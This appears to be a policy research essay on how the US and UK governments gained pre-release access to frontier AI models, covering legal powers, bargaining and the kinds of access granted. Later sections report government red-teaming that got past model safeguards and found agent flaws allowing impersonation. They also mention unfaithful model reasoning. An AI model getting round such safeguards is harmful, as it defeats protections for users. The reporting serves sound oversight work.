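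The agency would struggle to use many of the July commitments this way. It would have to show that a statement was false, which is difficult with a promise to engage with governments "as appropriate". It would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim about privacy than for a promise to brief officials on cyber capabilities. Promises made to officials in private don't reach consumers. The law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a more specific public promise carries more legal risk.

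Section 5 also covers unfair practices. The FTC must show that such a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The agency has used this argument against companies with poor data security. Most of those cases ended in settlements that required specific security measures and third-party audits. In several, companies had to delete models built with illegally collected data. A similar settlement with an AI developer could require outside inspection, which Congress has not done.

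But the FTC would reach such a settlement only after building a case, usually about a product already on sale. LawAI saw little sign that the agency wanted a wider role in AI safety, and cited other commentators who thought section 5 would be an "awkward tool" for addressing dangers such as weapons development.

### Whether a president can order vetting

Compulsory testing came up again in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had given selected organisations access to its model Mythos, which could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, instead of releasing it generally. The Trump administration was considering a review system in which developers would give the government "first access" to models with strong cyber capabilities. In *Kicking the Tires*, published by Lawfare, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined whether the president could make such a system compulsory.

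They thought it unlikely that existing law gave the government this power. They quickly dismissed the emergency powers act and the Communications Act because courts would probably reject the interpretations needed to apply either one to a review of American companies. They considered the Defense Production Act (DPA) more closely but concluded that forcing a company to disclose a model "does not fit neatly" into any of its powers. They read Title VII as a set of provisions for administering the rest of the Act, and its information power as intended for finding weak points in supply chains.

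Ball and Frazier are more sceptical than LawAI about using Title VII for AI, but they were mostly answering a different question. LawAI thinks section 705 could support reports, which is compatible with Ball and Frazier's view that it can't support compulsory vetting. How broadly to read the word "inspect" is a real point of dispute. Ball and Frazier describe a power to inspect companies' "books, records and properties", and a government lawyer could argue that a model is property and that sending it test questions is a way of inspecting it. The government would have to explain why testing a chatbot for hacking skills helps it to administer an Act about industrial capacity. As far as is publicly known, no administration has tried this argument in court.

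Ball and Frazier describe their legal review as preliminary, and their affiliations include the Mercatus Center and the Cato Institute, which generally favour light regulation, but their conclusion on the central point is close to LawAI's. LawAI thought the government could in theory use Title I to allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its safety conditions, which would be a form of licensing. It added that this would be unprecedented and that nobody had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. Even during the Covid-19 pandemic, officials used Title I to speed up the production of masks and ventilators, not to stop anyone making anything. The government's 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic was part of a separate dispute.

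Ball and Frazier themselves proposed a voluntary scheme in which developers would give CAISI two or three weeks to test models with important new capabilities before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, could use an existing emergency fund to pay for help to exposed organisations. That would need no new law, but a company could refuse to take part.

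### Why Britain's institute had no powers

UK AISI had none of the four powers. Ministers created it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology without an Act of Parliament. A British government can set up a team, hire researchers and sign agreements on its ordinary authority, but it needs legislation to force a private company to hand something over. Parliament had passed no such legislation for frontier models. The government stated in the institute's founding paper that the institute was not a regulator.

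This followed from a policy ministers had already chosen. In a March 2023 white paper, they set out principles for AI and asked existing regulators to apply them, without at first giving the principles legal force. Each regulator could demand information within its own field. The Information Commissioner could ask how a company handled personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority could require documents when it investigated a market, but neither was responsible for finding out whether a model could help someone grow a pathogen.

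Parliament was capable of writing a stronger power. The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023, a week before UK AISI's launch. It lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require information from social media and search companies and remotely watch them run tests that Ofcom specifies. The Act applies to American companies with enough British users. If ministers had wanted a law on frontier AI that autumn, the Act would have been a reasonable model.

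Such a law would have been harder to enforce against frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco. Parliament can make rules for foreign companies, but British courts have little power to enforce them beyond a company's staff, assets and sales in Britain. The Online Safety Act addresses this by regulating services that people in Britain use, but a model still in development has no public users.

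Britain could have made testing a condition of selling a model in the country. A developer that objected might then have launched in America first. UK AISI would have had to test a model that people abroad were already using, and a cyberattack or pathogen developed with that model could still have reached Britain. The threat of losing the British market would also have worked only if the company valued that market more than it disliked the inspection.

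These objections apply less to Google DeepMind, which is owned by the American company Alphabet but has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London. British officials could have enforced an order against it much more easily. But a law that in practice affected only one of the three leading developers would have penalised the one that had stayed in Britain, and ministers were trying to attract the other two.

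### A fact in 2023, increasingly a choice since

In July 2023 no official in Washington or London had a clear right to test an unreleased model, and neither government could have obtained one by the end of the year because legislation is slow. The British government published its first white paper on online harms in April 2019, four and a half years before the Online Safety Act became law. Officials who wanted access to models before the Bletchley summit in November therefore had to seek it without a testing power. In Britain, such a power was also harder to establish because two of the three companies were based outside the country.

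The lack of compulsory reports in the United States was much more of a choice. Biden could require them without a vote in Congress, and the Commerce Department had the reporting system running within about three months. The White House could have issued the order before it asked for voluntary commitments. It may have preferred to see what the companies would offer first, or it may not yet have known what to ask for. Since January 2025 the choice has been Trump's, except during the weeks when the DPA had lapsed.

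The American and British governments also have less excuse than they once did for lacking a legal right to test models. Congress and Parliament have had more than three years since the first deals to create one, and in that time the European Union has given its officials a legal power to evaluate models, including American ones. Britain still has difficulty reaching companies abroad. The United States never had that problem, because the companies that signed the July commitments were American. It now lacks the power mainly because of decisions by Congress and two presidents.

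## Why did these gaps lead officials to negotiate?

A government short of testers and legal powers can negotiate with AI companies, but it can also pass a law, wait, or hire people first and ask for access later. British and American officials mostly chose to ask the companies for help, and they explained why in speeches, committee hearings and interviews.

### What British ministers said

Sunak (2023) gave the best-known explanation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the Bletchley summit. He asked how the government could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He said that only the developers were testing models, so the government would build its own capability to evaluate them before it regulated.

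The difficulty of writing laws was his second reason, though. He had first said that not rushing to regulate was "a point of principle", because his government would always presume in favour of innovation, and he then introduced the difficulty with the words "in any case". City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak* reports that he gave the two reasons in the same order when someone asked him about regulation the same day.

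Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, based his argument more on the lack of knowledge. He told a House of Lords committee in November that the government had no philosophical objection to legislation, but that the evidence needed to write it for frontier AI did not exist anywhere in the world. According to the Communications and Digital Select Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he said voluntary testing let the government try measures and revise them, and that it "brings the industry with us". A bishop on the committee asked what would happen if companies declined to follow the government's safety suggestions. Camrose replied that, if they had broken no existing rule, their refusal would be "a piece of evidence to say that we need to regulate".

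Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, told MPs on 13 December that a British law takes about a year on average and that the next models were due within six months. "We did not really have a year," she said, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She also said she wanted Britain to be the home of AI jobs and did not want to stifle innovation.

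The committee's chair, Greg Clark, then asked how a much smaller law would stifle innovation: a one-clause bill requiring existing regulators to have "due regard" to the government's AI principles. The government had said in its March 2023 white paper that it expected to introduce this duty. Donelan answered that it would be peculiar to legislate on just one aspect of AI, and that the government first wanted a full understanding of the risks. But ministers had already written the principles, and they could tell regulators to consider them without knowing what the next frontier model can do, so ignorance about frontier models is a poor explanation for putting off that bill.

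Donelan's department, DSIT, set out its formal position two months later. DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024) describes the government's "first challenge" as "one of knowledge" and predicts that every country will have to legislate "once understanding of risk has matured". Before legislating, ministers would want to be satisfied that:

- existing measures were no longer adequate, and existing legal powers could not fill the gap
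- they had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks
- they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
- a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition

Better testing would help ministers judge the risks and choose measures, but they would still have to make a political judgement about how much innovation to give up for safety.

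### What American officials said

The White House was more concerned with speed. Zients, the chief of staff, said in mid-2023 that regulation could be slow and "we cannot afford to wait a year or two", according to the law firm Pillsbury. WilmerHale reported that he also drew a lesson from social media, whose downsides the government had failed to anticipate.

Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, later spoke quite openly about this dependence. In March 2024 he told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that one of the things he valued most from companies was "a very detailed technical understanding" of what the technology could do and how fast it was advancing. That June he told a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024) that companies had lent technical expertise and promised early access to their systems. In December, at an event recorded in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024),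 he said the government had "very little control over what companies put out". He didn't think private leadership was bad, and he said the administration had tried to take a light touch.

These interviews show that officials felt dependent on the companies, but they are weaker evidence that the White House made its July 2023 deal to learn about unreleased models. When the podcast's host asked Buchanan whether companies sent their safety reports to the government first, he said no, because they had made their commitments to the public as well as to the president. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) found that neither the White House commitments nor similar Canadian and international frameworks required companies to share information before deployment. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credited only two of 16 signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI,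 with sharing information with the government, although others may have briefed officials privately.

An administration negotiating mainly for knowledge would presumably have asked for more than this. That motive better explains the access pledge Sunak obtained in June 2023 and US AISI's agreements of August 2024.

### The case for learning first

No official set out the whole argument step by step, but their statements add up to something like this:

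1. Good rules for frontier models require knowledge of what the models can do.
2. Only the companies have that knowledge.
3. Governments cannot force the companies to share it soon.
4. Governments should therefore cooperate first and legislate later.

**Do good rules require this knowledge?** On the day of Sunak's speech, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called the idea that we do not understand AI "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), because researchers had spent years explaining how it works and mapping its social and ethical risks. Ministers could fairly reply that studying bias in existing systems doesn't show whether next year's model will help someone grow a pathogen.

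Their reply works for some laws and not others. Parliament would need to know a lot about frontier models to set a safe limit on a dangerous ability, but much less to give officials a right to test models before release, since the point of that law would be to obtain the missing knowledge. It would have to define which models the law covered, but in February 2024 DSIT had already suggested combining the computing power used in training with scores on capability tests. DSIT thought that together these could predict a model's abilities "reasonably well".

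American officials had also shown that a government can regulate with imperfect knowledge and correct its mistakes. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Buchanan, who worked on the policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that they should have used a different measure of chip performance, one the government adopted a year later. But the Commerce Department can amend a regulation more easily than Parliament can amend an Act, so British ministers had more reason to worry about a law going out of date.

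The companies had the unreleased models and many of the testers, but they may not have fully understood AI themselves. Camrose told the Lords that AI was "fully understood by precisely nobody", and Donelan mentioned a claim that everyone who truly understood the most advanced AI would fit into one train carriage. The argument that officials depended on the companies is stronger if it is that officials could learn about new models only by testing them, and that the companies controlled those models until release. Donelan said her team had already evaluated some earlier models.

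Governments could not quickly obtain a right to test unreleased models, although Biden showed in October 2023 that a president could order companies to report their own test results. Donelan's timetable is a good reason to seek a voluntary deal at once, but not to delay a bill, since ministers could have done both. New models come out every few months, so a government that won't legislate while one is on its way will never legislate. Donelan's answer was that a rushed law could be a bad one. That may be right, but it is a concern about knowledge and innovation and has little to do with the timetable.

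The case for cooperating first depends on whether it makes a later law harder to pass. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) warned that politicians could use the American commitments as a reason to slow tougher bills. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes a similar concern that voluntary relationships between these institutes and industry could reduce support for regulation. DSIT's conditions make this more likely in Britain. If ministers will legislate only when they lose confidence in voluntary measures, companies can postpone a law by cooperating just enough to keep that confidence.

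Camrose's reply to the bishop suggests that companies might instead cooperate because they expect a law if they refuse. But this works only if they believe the threat, and two weeks after Camrose made it, Donelan told MPs that the government planned no AI bill in that session of Parliament.

### A simple model of the bargain

The mathematician John Nash published a theory of bargaining in 1950 that shows why threats and alternatives matter. In a simple version, two sides can create a certain amount of value by cooperating. Each also has a fallback, which is what it is left with if they fail to agree. The gain from a deal is the total value minus the two fallbacks. Each side gets:

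its own fallback + ½ × (total value − both fallbacks)

The half share comes from Nash's rule that the two sides choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains. If the total gain from a deal is G and the government takes g of it, the product is g × (G − g), which is largest when g is half of G.

Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation on testing is worth 12 in all to the government and the company. The government gets knowledge and political credit, and the company gets expert help and official goodwill.

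In the first case, the government can't test the model without the company's consent, so its fallback is 0. The company can release the model without government testing, so its fallback is 6. The gain from a deal is 12 − 0 − 6 = 6, and each side gets half. The government ends up with 0 + 3 = 3 and the company with 6 + 3 = 9.

In the second case, the government can compel access, though this takes legal work and time. The government's fallback rises to 4, and the company's falls to 2 because officials will inspect its model whether it agrees or not. The gain from a deal is still 12 − 4 − 2 = 6, but now the government gets 4 + 3 = 7 and the company gets 2 + 3 = 5.

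Even a government with strong powers does better by negotiating with an AI company, because testing goes more smoothly when the company's engineers help. So negotiating is not, on its own, evidence that officials were dependent on the company. Dependence is more likely to show in the terms of the deal.

A government can get better terms by raising its own fallback, for instance by hiring people who can test released models without help, or by lowering the company's, for instance by credibly threatening to legislate. The government gains half a point for each point that its own fallback rises or the company's falls. In the second case, the legal power raises the government's fallback by 4 and lowers the company's by 4, so the government gains 2 + 2 = 4.

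This bargaining model assumes that both sides know what a deal is worth, but officials wanted access because they didn't know what the AI models could do. It also assumes that both sides keep their word, though nobody could enforce these promises. It leaves out that governments negotiate with several companies and return for each new AI model, so one deal can change the fallbacks in the next. An equal split assumes that both sides can wait equally long, but Sunak wanted an agreement to announce at a summit on a fixed date, and the companies were under less pressure.

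The total may also fall below 12. Camrose's remark about bringing the industry along implies that companies would cooperate less under compulsion. If compulsion cut the total to 8 in the second case, the government would get 4 + 1 = 5, still more than the 3 it gets without legal power. With a weaker legal power or a bigger loss of cooperation, the government could get more from voluntary deals.

### Expertise as something to trade

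Companies can also gain influence without threatening to walk away. In 2002 the political scientist Pieter Bouwen described how companies lobbying the European Union give officials "access goods", information they need to make policy, in return for being allowed to take part in the process. One of these goods is expert knowledge. Bouwen expected the European Commission to want it most, because the Commission drafts laws and needs technical detail early, and he expected large companies to be especially good at supplying it. Access gives a company opportunities to persuade officials, which its critics may not get, though it doesn't guarantee influence.

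The White House deal fits this pattern fairly well. Buchanan told the Washington AI Network that the administration brought in the chief executives in May 2023 to discuss voluntary commitments and then worked with the companies on the text. The companies that understood the technology best therefore helped write their own commitments.

Expertise also seems to have influenced who was invited to Bletchley. Camrose acknowledged criticism that most of the AI companies there were large, and explained that they were the closest to producing frontier models. Clark asked Donelan whether leading companies might welcome safety measures that kept rivals out, and suggested that they would naturally say they were keen to cooperate. Donelan stressed that the summit also included civil society and businesses with as few as five employees.

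The Lords committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, asked Camrose how he would avoid regulatory capture, the steering of public policy toward the regulated industry's interests. Camrose talked mostly about helping smaller companies compete, through skills, computing power and perhaps open-source models. More competition could weaken the largest companies' hold on the market, but it would do little to reduce officials' need to learn about a model from the company that built it.

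Access to an unreleased model also gives a company more bargaining power than ordinary expertise does. Officials keep what an adviser teaches them and can check it with someone else, but only its developer can grant access to an unreleased model, and officials have to ask again for each new one.

### Other reasons for voluntary deals

Officials also negotiated for reasons that had little to do with dependence, such as slow legislation. PBS described the July 2023 commitments as an immediate way of addressing risks before a longer push for laws in Congress. This explanation applies better to Washington than to London, where the government had a majority in the House of Commons and chose not to propose a bill.

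Both governments were also in a hurry. Sunak said at Bletchley that binding requirements would probably be necessary but that it was time to move quickly without laws (Landi, 2023, *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’, Rishi Sunak says*). If speed had been the main reason, he would probably have started work on a bill alongside the deal. The White House did something similar in July, when it announced that it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation.

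Industrial policy explains the British approach better than a lack of knowledge does. Sunak promised in his October speech that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and he boasted that all the leading AI companies had chosen Britain for their European headquarters. If ignorance were the main obstacle to legislation, the government should become readier to legislate as it learns more, but a government mainly trying to attract investment may stay reluctant. Britain has hired many skilled testers since 2023 and still has no law giving them a right to test. This counts against ignorance as the main obstacle, though dependence on the companies for access could still be a reason.

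Officials also had a diplomatic reason to negotiate. Sunak told his audience that companies had given Britain privileged access "uniquely in the world", which made the country a more convincing host for the summit. If prestige had been the main aim, he would probably have cared more about announcing access than about its exact terms. The vague pledge of June 2023 fits that explanation, but a government with few good alternatives might also have had to accept such a pledge.

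The European Union legislated despite a shortage of testers. It agreed its AI Act in December 2023, although Donelan had heard in Brussels that its AI Office would not be fully functional for two to three years. But the EU had started work on the law in 2021, and it had fewer frontier developers to lose than Britain or the United States.

Internal government papers from 2023 would be better evidence than any of the speeches. They might show whether British officials considered a legal right to test models and why ministers decided against it. If ministers dropped the idea after a company threatened to withhold its models, that would be strong evidence of dependence. If the papers dealt mostly with investment, industrial policy would be the better explanation.

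## What access did governments get, and what did they give for it?

In the summer of 2023, the British government asked leading AI companies for the weights of their models, and the companies refused. Officials settled for testing the models remotely on the companies' own computers. Two years later, British and American testers were working with versions that had no safeguards, and they could read signals from inside the companies' safety systems. In return, the companies got public credit for cooperating and expert help with security.

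### The request for model weights

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree at a Downing Street meeting on 24 May 2023 that a government taskforce could test their latest models before release. When he announced the deal on 12 June, the two sides had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" but not the technical details. A small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what the companies had promised.

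The phrase could have meant that the companies would hand over the weights, which would let officials study the models more deeply than by chatting with them. It could also have meant installing the models on government hardware secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets or biological weapons. Or the companies might just send a link to a model on their own machines, where company staff could watch what the government asked.

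Officials asked for the models' weights, and relations with the companies became strained. The weights were the companies' most valuable intellectual property. If the companies gave them to one government, others would ask too, including undemocratic ones. The companies had also spent millions of dollars on security to stop hostile actors from stealing their models, and a second copy in Whitehall would also have needed protection.

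Officials dropped the request after it became clear that they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately admitted that it had been a mistake to ask. TIME's account suggests that this happened fairly quickly, but Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023), a summary of a Financial Times story, reported on 29 September that officials were still negotiating to examine how the models worked internally. The developers feared exposing proprietary information and becoming targets for cyberattacks.

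Their worry about security was reasonable, and nobody has fully resolved it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* quotes Hurel as saying that the risks of giving outside testers access "remain poorly mapped and inadequately standardised".

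### Private tests on the companies' computers

Once officials had given up on getting the model weights, they had to stop the companies from watching the tests. A company that knows the questions can adjust its model to answer them safely without fixing the underlying fault. It might do this on purpose, or its staff might unthinkingly use the questions as training material.

The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the government's tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers would not enter classified information into the models, and used harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, by then UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a tester can ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed advice on that one can do the same for a dangerous one.

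Both halves of the compromise have a weakness. A tester connected to someone else's server can't easily check what the server records, so the government had to take the companies' word on logging. Substitutes work only if a model's skill carries over from the harmless case to the dangerous one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that testers need to validate these substitutes carefully, with evidence and help from specialists.

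### Weakness or a needless request?

TIME called the episode "an early lesson in where the real power lay". Officials had come to believe that keeping the companies friendly was far more important than pressing them, because the taskforce might lose the access it relied on if they quarreled. They had no law to fall back on and few testers of their own.

But Britain may also have been unable to use the model weights it asked for. In January 2025, TIME reported that UK AISI still lacked the infrastructure and expertise to search a frontier model's weights for dangers. Most of the people who could do that worked at the big AI companies. Irving said the institute would "ask again, more intensely" if it came to need the weights.

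The refusal to hand over the weights is weak evidence of which side was stronger. In the simple bargaining model, two sides do best when they leave out of a deal anything that one would lose more by giving up than the other would gain. If the weights were worth 1 to the government and a company would have lost 5 by giving them up, including them would have cut the deal's total value by 4. Even a government in a strong bargaining position would have done better to drop the request in exchange for something else, such as more time for testing.

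The officials regretted asking at all, which suggests they felt they could easily lose their access. A government with a good fallback can ask for too much and be refused without losing much. But the companies agreed not to log the tests, though no law required this, so Britain had some say in the terms.

The government could run its tests without the weights only because it had agreed not to use classified material. With the weights, it could have run the model on its own secure hardware and asked about the real pathogens.

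### What each kind of access shows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that testers who can only send a model questions and read its answers will miss serious faults, and that the public can't interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had. David Krueger, a co-author, had been an early recruit to the British taskforce. Three other co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models before release and would benefit from better access.

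A tester with black-box access, who can only query a model, can prove with one clear example that it will do something harmful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, since the answers show how the system behaves in practice, whatever its internal design. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as still typical of most outside evaluations.

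Black-box testing can't prove that a harmful behaviour is absent. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 randomly chosen questions and gets no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the tester can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But a model that answers 100 million such questions a day could still give almost 30,000 dangerous answers. Attackers also don't choose their questions at random, so they may get dangerous answers more often than the tester's estimate suggests.

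The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, interviewed 16 experts for *Under the radar?* (2024). Most agreed that evaluations can't prove a model safe.

**Versions with safeguards removed.** When a public chatbot refuses to answer a question about toxins, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or was trained to refuse. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and many add classifiers, which are separate programs that scan inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" version lacks the refusal training. Testing that version with the classifiers switched off gives a better idea of what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards.

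UK AISI's *Early lessons* lists access to a version of the model without safeguards among the things it needs for good tests, together with the version the company plans to release, since only the second shows how well the safeguards work. The release version can still change after the test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a government tests one version and the public gets another with different safety features. Sharing an unprotected model is also risky for the company, since a dishonest tester could use it to prepare a real attack.

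Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it on extra examples. Casper and colleagues cited research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal abilities that don't appear in ordinary use, and show what a thief or a customer might get from the model by retraining it. The company can allow this without handing over the weights. OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 on its own servers, and UK AISI has asked for the same kind of access to the models it tests.

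The results can be hard to interpret. If fine-tuning fails to produce an ability, the tester may have used poor examples or run out of time. If it succeeds, the extra training may have taught the model something new.

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide some of this text from users. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the text helps testers tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a real lack of ability. The text is not a reliable record, though. Casper and colleagues pointed to evidence that language models' explanations of their decisions often don't match how the models reached those decisions.

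A classifier's score rates how suspicious a message is, which is more useful to a tester than knowing only whether the message was blocked. Companies can also share the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester who can only sample its answers needs about 30,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A tester with the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, though this misses the same advice in different words. Companies have reason to be cautious about sharing these probabilities, because testers can sometimes use them to deduce a model's size and design.

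Testers with full access to a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, which makes the search for faults far more systematic. They can also examine what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. A black-box tester can only try many conversations and see whether this happens, while a tester with the weights can check whether the model's internal state reveals if the user is liberal or conservative. If it doesn't, the model has no basis for treating the two differently.

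These methods were still immature in 2024, as Casper and colleagues acknowledged, so British officials would have gained less from the weights in 2023 than the phrase "full access" implies. Some evaluators interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that good practice required the weights, while one thought it depended on the evaluation. The AI Security Institute has since advised that full access allows better estimates of worst-case harm, especially for models whose weights anyone can download and modify.

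A tester can also use the weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggested software that would let auditors run almost any analysis on a model while it stayed on the developer's servers, or secure rooms at the company's offices. They compared this to inspecting nuclear sites, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Either arrangement would have answered the companies' main objection in 2023, which was to a complete handover, but TIME doesn't mention anyone proposing either. British testers could still have been watched during on-site testing, however, and designing software that was both flexible and secure was still an open research problem.

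**Training information.** Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for facts about how a company built and tested its model. If testers know the training data included many virology papers, they know to test for dangerous abilities in that field. They can also check whether the model scored well on a test because it had seen the answers. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of information about training data that companies could share, from a list of excluded topics to a detailed breakdown that testers can search under supervision.

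Officials could not reliably predict what a model can do even from its full training data, and testers who get only summaries have to trust that they are accurate. OpenAI assured METR, the evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. That is useful, but much less so than seeing the results. Companies also hold the records of what happens after release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists users' conversations and reports of safety incidents among the data that outside researchers can't normally get.

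According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, companies in May 2024 usually let government institutes send prompts to a model but not see its training data. UK AISI still lacked training information in 2026.

### The American agreements of August 2024

The United States reached formal agreements later than Britain, and the published terms are short. US AISI's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to models before and after release, and for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. NIST announced that the institute would also work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

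The announcement did not define a "major" new model, set a minimum time for testing or specify any of the deeper kinds of access. It also gave no rule for what a company should do if the institute found a serious danger. Officials may have settled some of these points in the memoranda or in later talks.

The agreements were still a clear advance on the White House's 2023 commitments, because they named a government agency that would receive the models. The institute used this access within months. TIME described joint British and American tests in which a version of Claude did better than any other model the testers had tried at software tasks that might speed up AI research. The testers could also "routinely" get around its safeguards.

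Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the deals came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. That timing may have helped, because companies facing a possible law have an incentive to show that voluntary testing works, but it doesn't prove this was why OpenAI and Anthropic signed. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

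### What deeper access produced in 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with CAISI and UK AISI. These are the most detailed public descriptions of what the US and UK governments received.

CAISI's main published result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI gave the centre early access to learn how the system was built, and the centre attacked the product after its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the centre found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

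CAISI's staff at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws because other protections stood in the way. They then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of learning about it. The company said the work had taken expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and machine learning, so in this case a government team had real skills to offer.

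UK AISI worked on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May 2025, through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a general way past them took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that the company would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

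Anthropic gave both agencies several early versions of the classifiers that guard its models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several types of weakness but gives no total. The company patched some of the weaknesses, but after one discovery it restructured its safeguards because a patch would have fixed only one example of a wider problem.

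The companies listed what they had shared:

| Kind of access | OpenAI to UK AISI | Anthropic to UK AISI and CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Versions with safeguards removed | Helpful-only models; some protections switched off | A range from unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal signals | Written reasoning of its safety-monitoring models | Classifier scores in real time |
| Documents | Policy on biological misuse; details of safeguard design | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, detailed content rules |
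| Fine-tuning | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Weights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

This access went far beyond the chatbot link that British officials had worried about in 2023. The companies' accounts also support much of what Casper and colleagues had argued. Anthropic wrote that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, and OpenAI acknowledged that UK AISI had found failures that would have been much harder to find without it. But a flaw that only a privileged tester can find is less urgent than one anybody could find.

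Nearly all the detail comes from the two companies, which had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The agencies' statements were brief. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirmed that the institute's staff had received non-public tools and details of safeguards, and referred readers to the companies for the findings. A count of reports also doesn't show how serious each flaw was, or whether the companies would have found it themselves.

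Companies gave governments the deepest access where the companies themselves had most to gain. A developer wants strong safeguards, so it has good reason to show a skilled tester how they work. It has much less reason to explain how it trained the model, because that would help officials anticipate the next model but do little to improve the product. Governments therefore learned a lot about whether people could get around the safeguards, and comparatively little about how the companies had trained the models.

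### What the companies got

The companies got expert testing at public expense. TIME noted that UK AISI could look like "a taxpayer-funded helper" for companies worth billions. Some of that help drew on secret government knowledge that the companies could not have bought. Anthropic also developed a classifier to detect nuclear misuse with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and used it on conversations with Claude.

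NIST came to describe this help as one of CAISI's purposes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) explains that Trump had assigned CAISI to work with American developers to protect the private sector from security risks. UK AISI said its own work was meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers secure their systems. The public benefits, as well as the company, when a company fixes a flaw in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. But officials who mainly help a company improve its product may find it harder to tell the public that the product isn't good enough.

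Companies also benefited from being able to cite government testing publicly. OpenAI and Anthropic both mentioned UK AISI's tests in the documents they published with o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic lists the British and American agencies on a page about how it keeps its voluntary commitments. Readers could easily take this as official approval, which neither agency gives. UK AISI has written that the science is too young for its tests to serve as certification.

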